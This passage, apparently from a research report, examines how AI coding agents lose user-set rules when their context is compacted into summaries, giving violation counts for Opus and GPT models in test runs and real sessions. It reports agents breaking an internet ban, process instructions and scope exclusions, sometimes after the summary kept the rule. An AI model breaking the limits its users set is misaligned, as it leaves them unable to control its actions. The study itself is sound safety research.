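| After compaction, rule missing | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| Could not be classified | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Opus usually broke a rule within about the first 30 steps of a run of about 1,400, while the original message was still in its context. Opus also kept the most rules in its summaries, so a developer who ranked these models by retention alone would have put it first and overlooked violations that compaction did not cause.

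Most violations by the GPT models came after a summary that had left out the rule. This does not establish that the omission caused the violations, because these models dropped most rules at almost every compaction, and a violation at a random moment would probably have followed such a summary too.

Salle and colleagues made a fairer comparison using runs with no violation before the first compaction. They compared how often agents broke a rule when the latest summary contained it and when it did not. All 26 later violations concerned the internet ban. Agents broke it after 23 of the 1,309 summaries that omitted it (1.8 percent) and after 3 of the 351 that kept it (0.9 percent). With only three violations in the second group, the difference could easily be due to chance. It could also reflect differences between models, because the researchers did not control which summaries kept the rule.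 Chen's experiment, which restored rules to the same summaries, is much stronger evidence that losing a rule can cause violations.

The real sessions give a similar result. Among constraints that became relevant again after compaction, agents violated 7 of the 24 that the summary had dropped (29 percent) and 26 of the 137 that it had kept (19 percent). This difference could also be due to chance, and reliably detecting one of this size would take nearly 300 constraints in each group. Agents violated 4 of the 7 dropped process instructions and 3 of the 19 kept ones. They violated none of the 6 dropped scope exclusions and 1 of the 19 kept ones.

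Half of the dropped constraints never became relevant again, so the drop rate overstates how many losses could have affected the agent's behaviour in those sessions. The violation counts do not measure harm, since an unwanted change to code formatting counts the same as an irreversible deletion.
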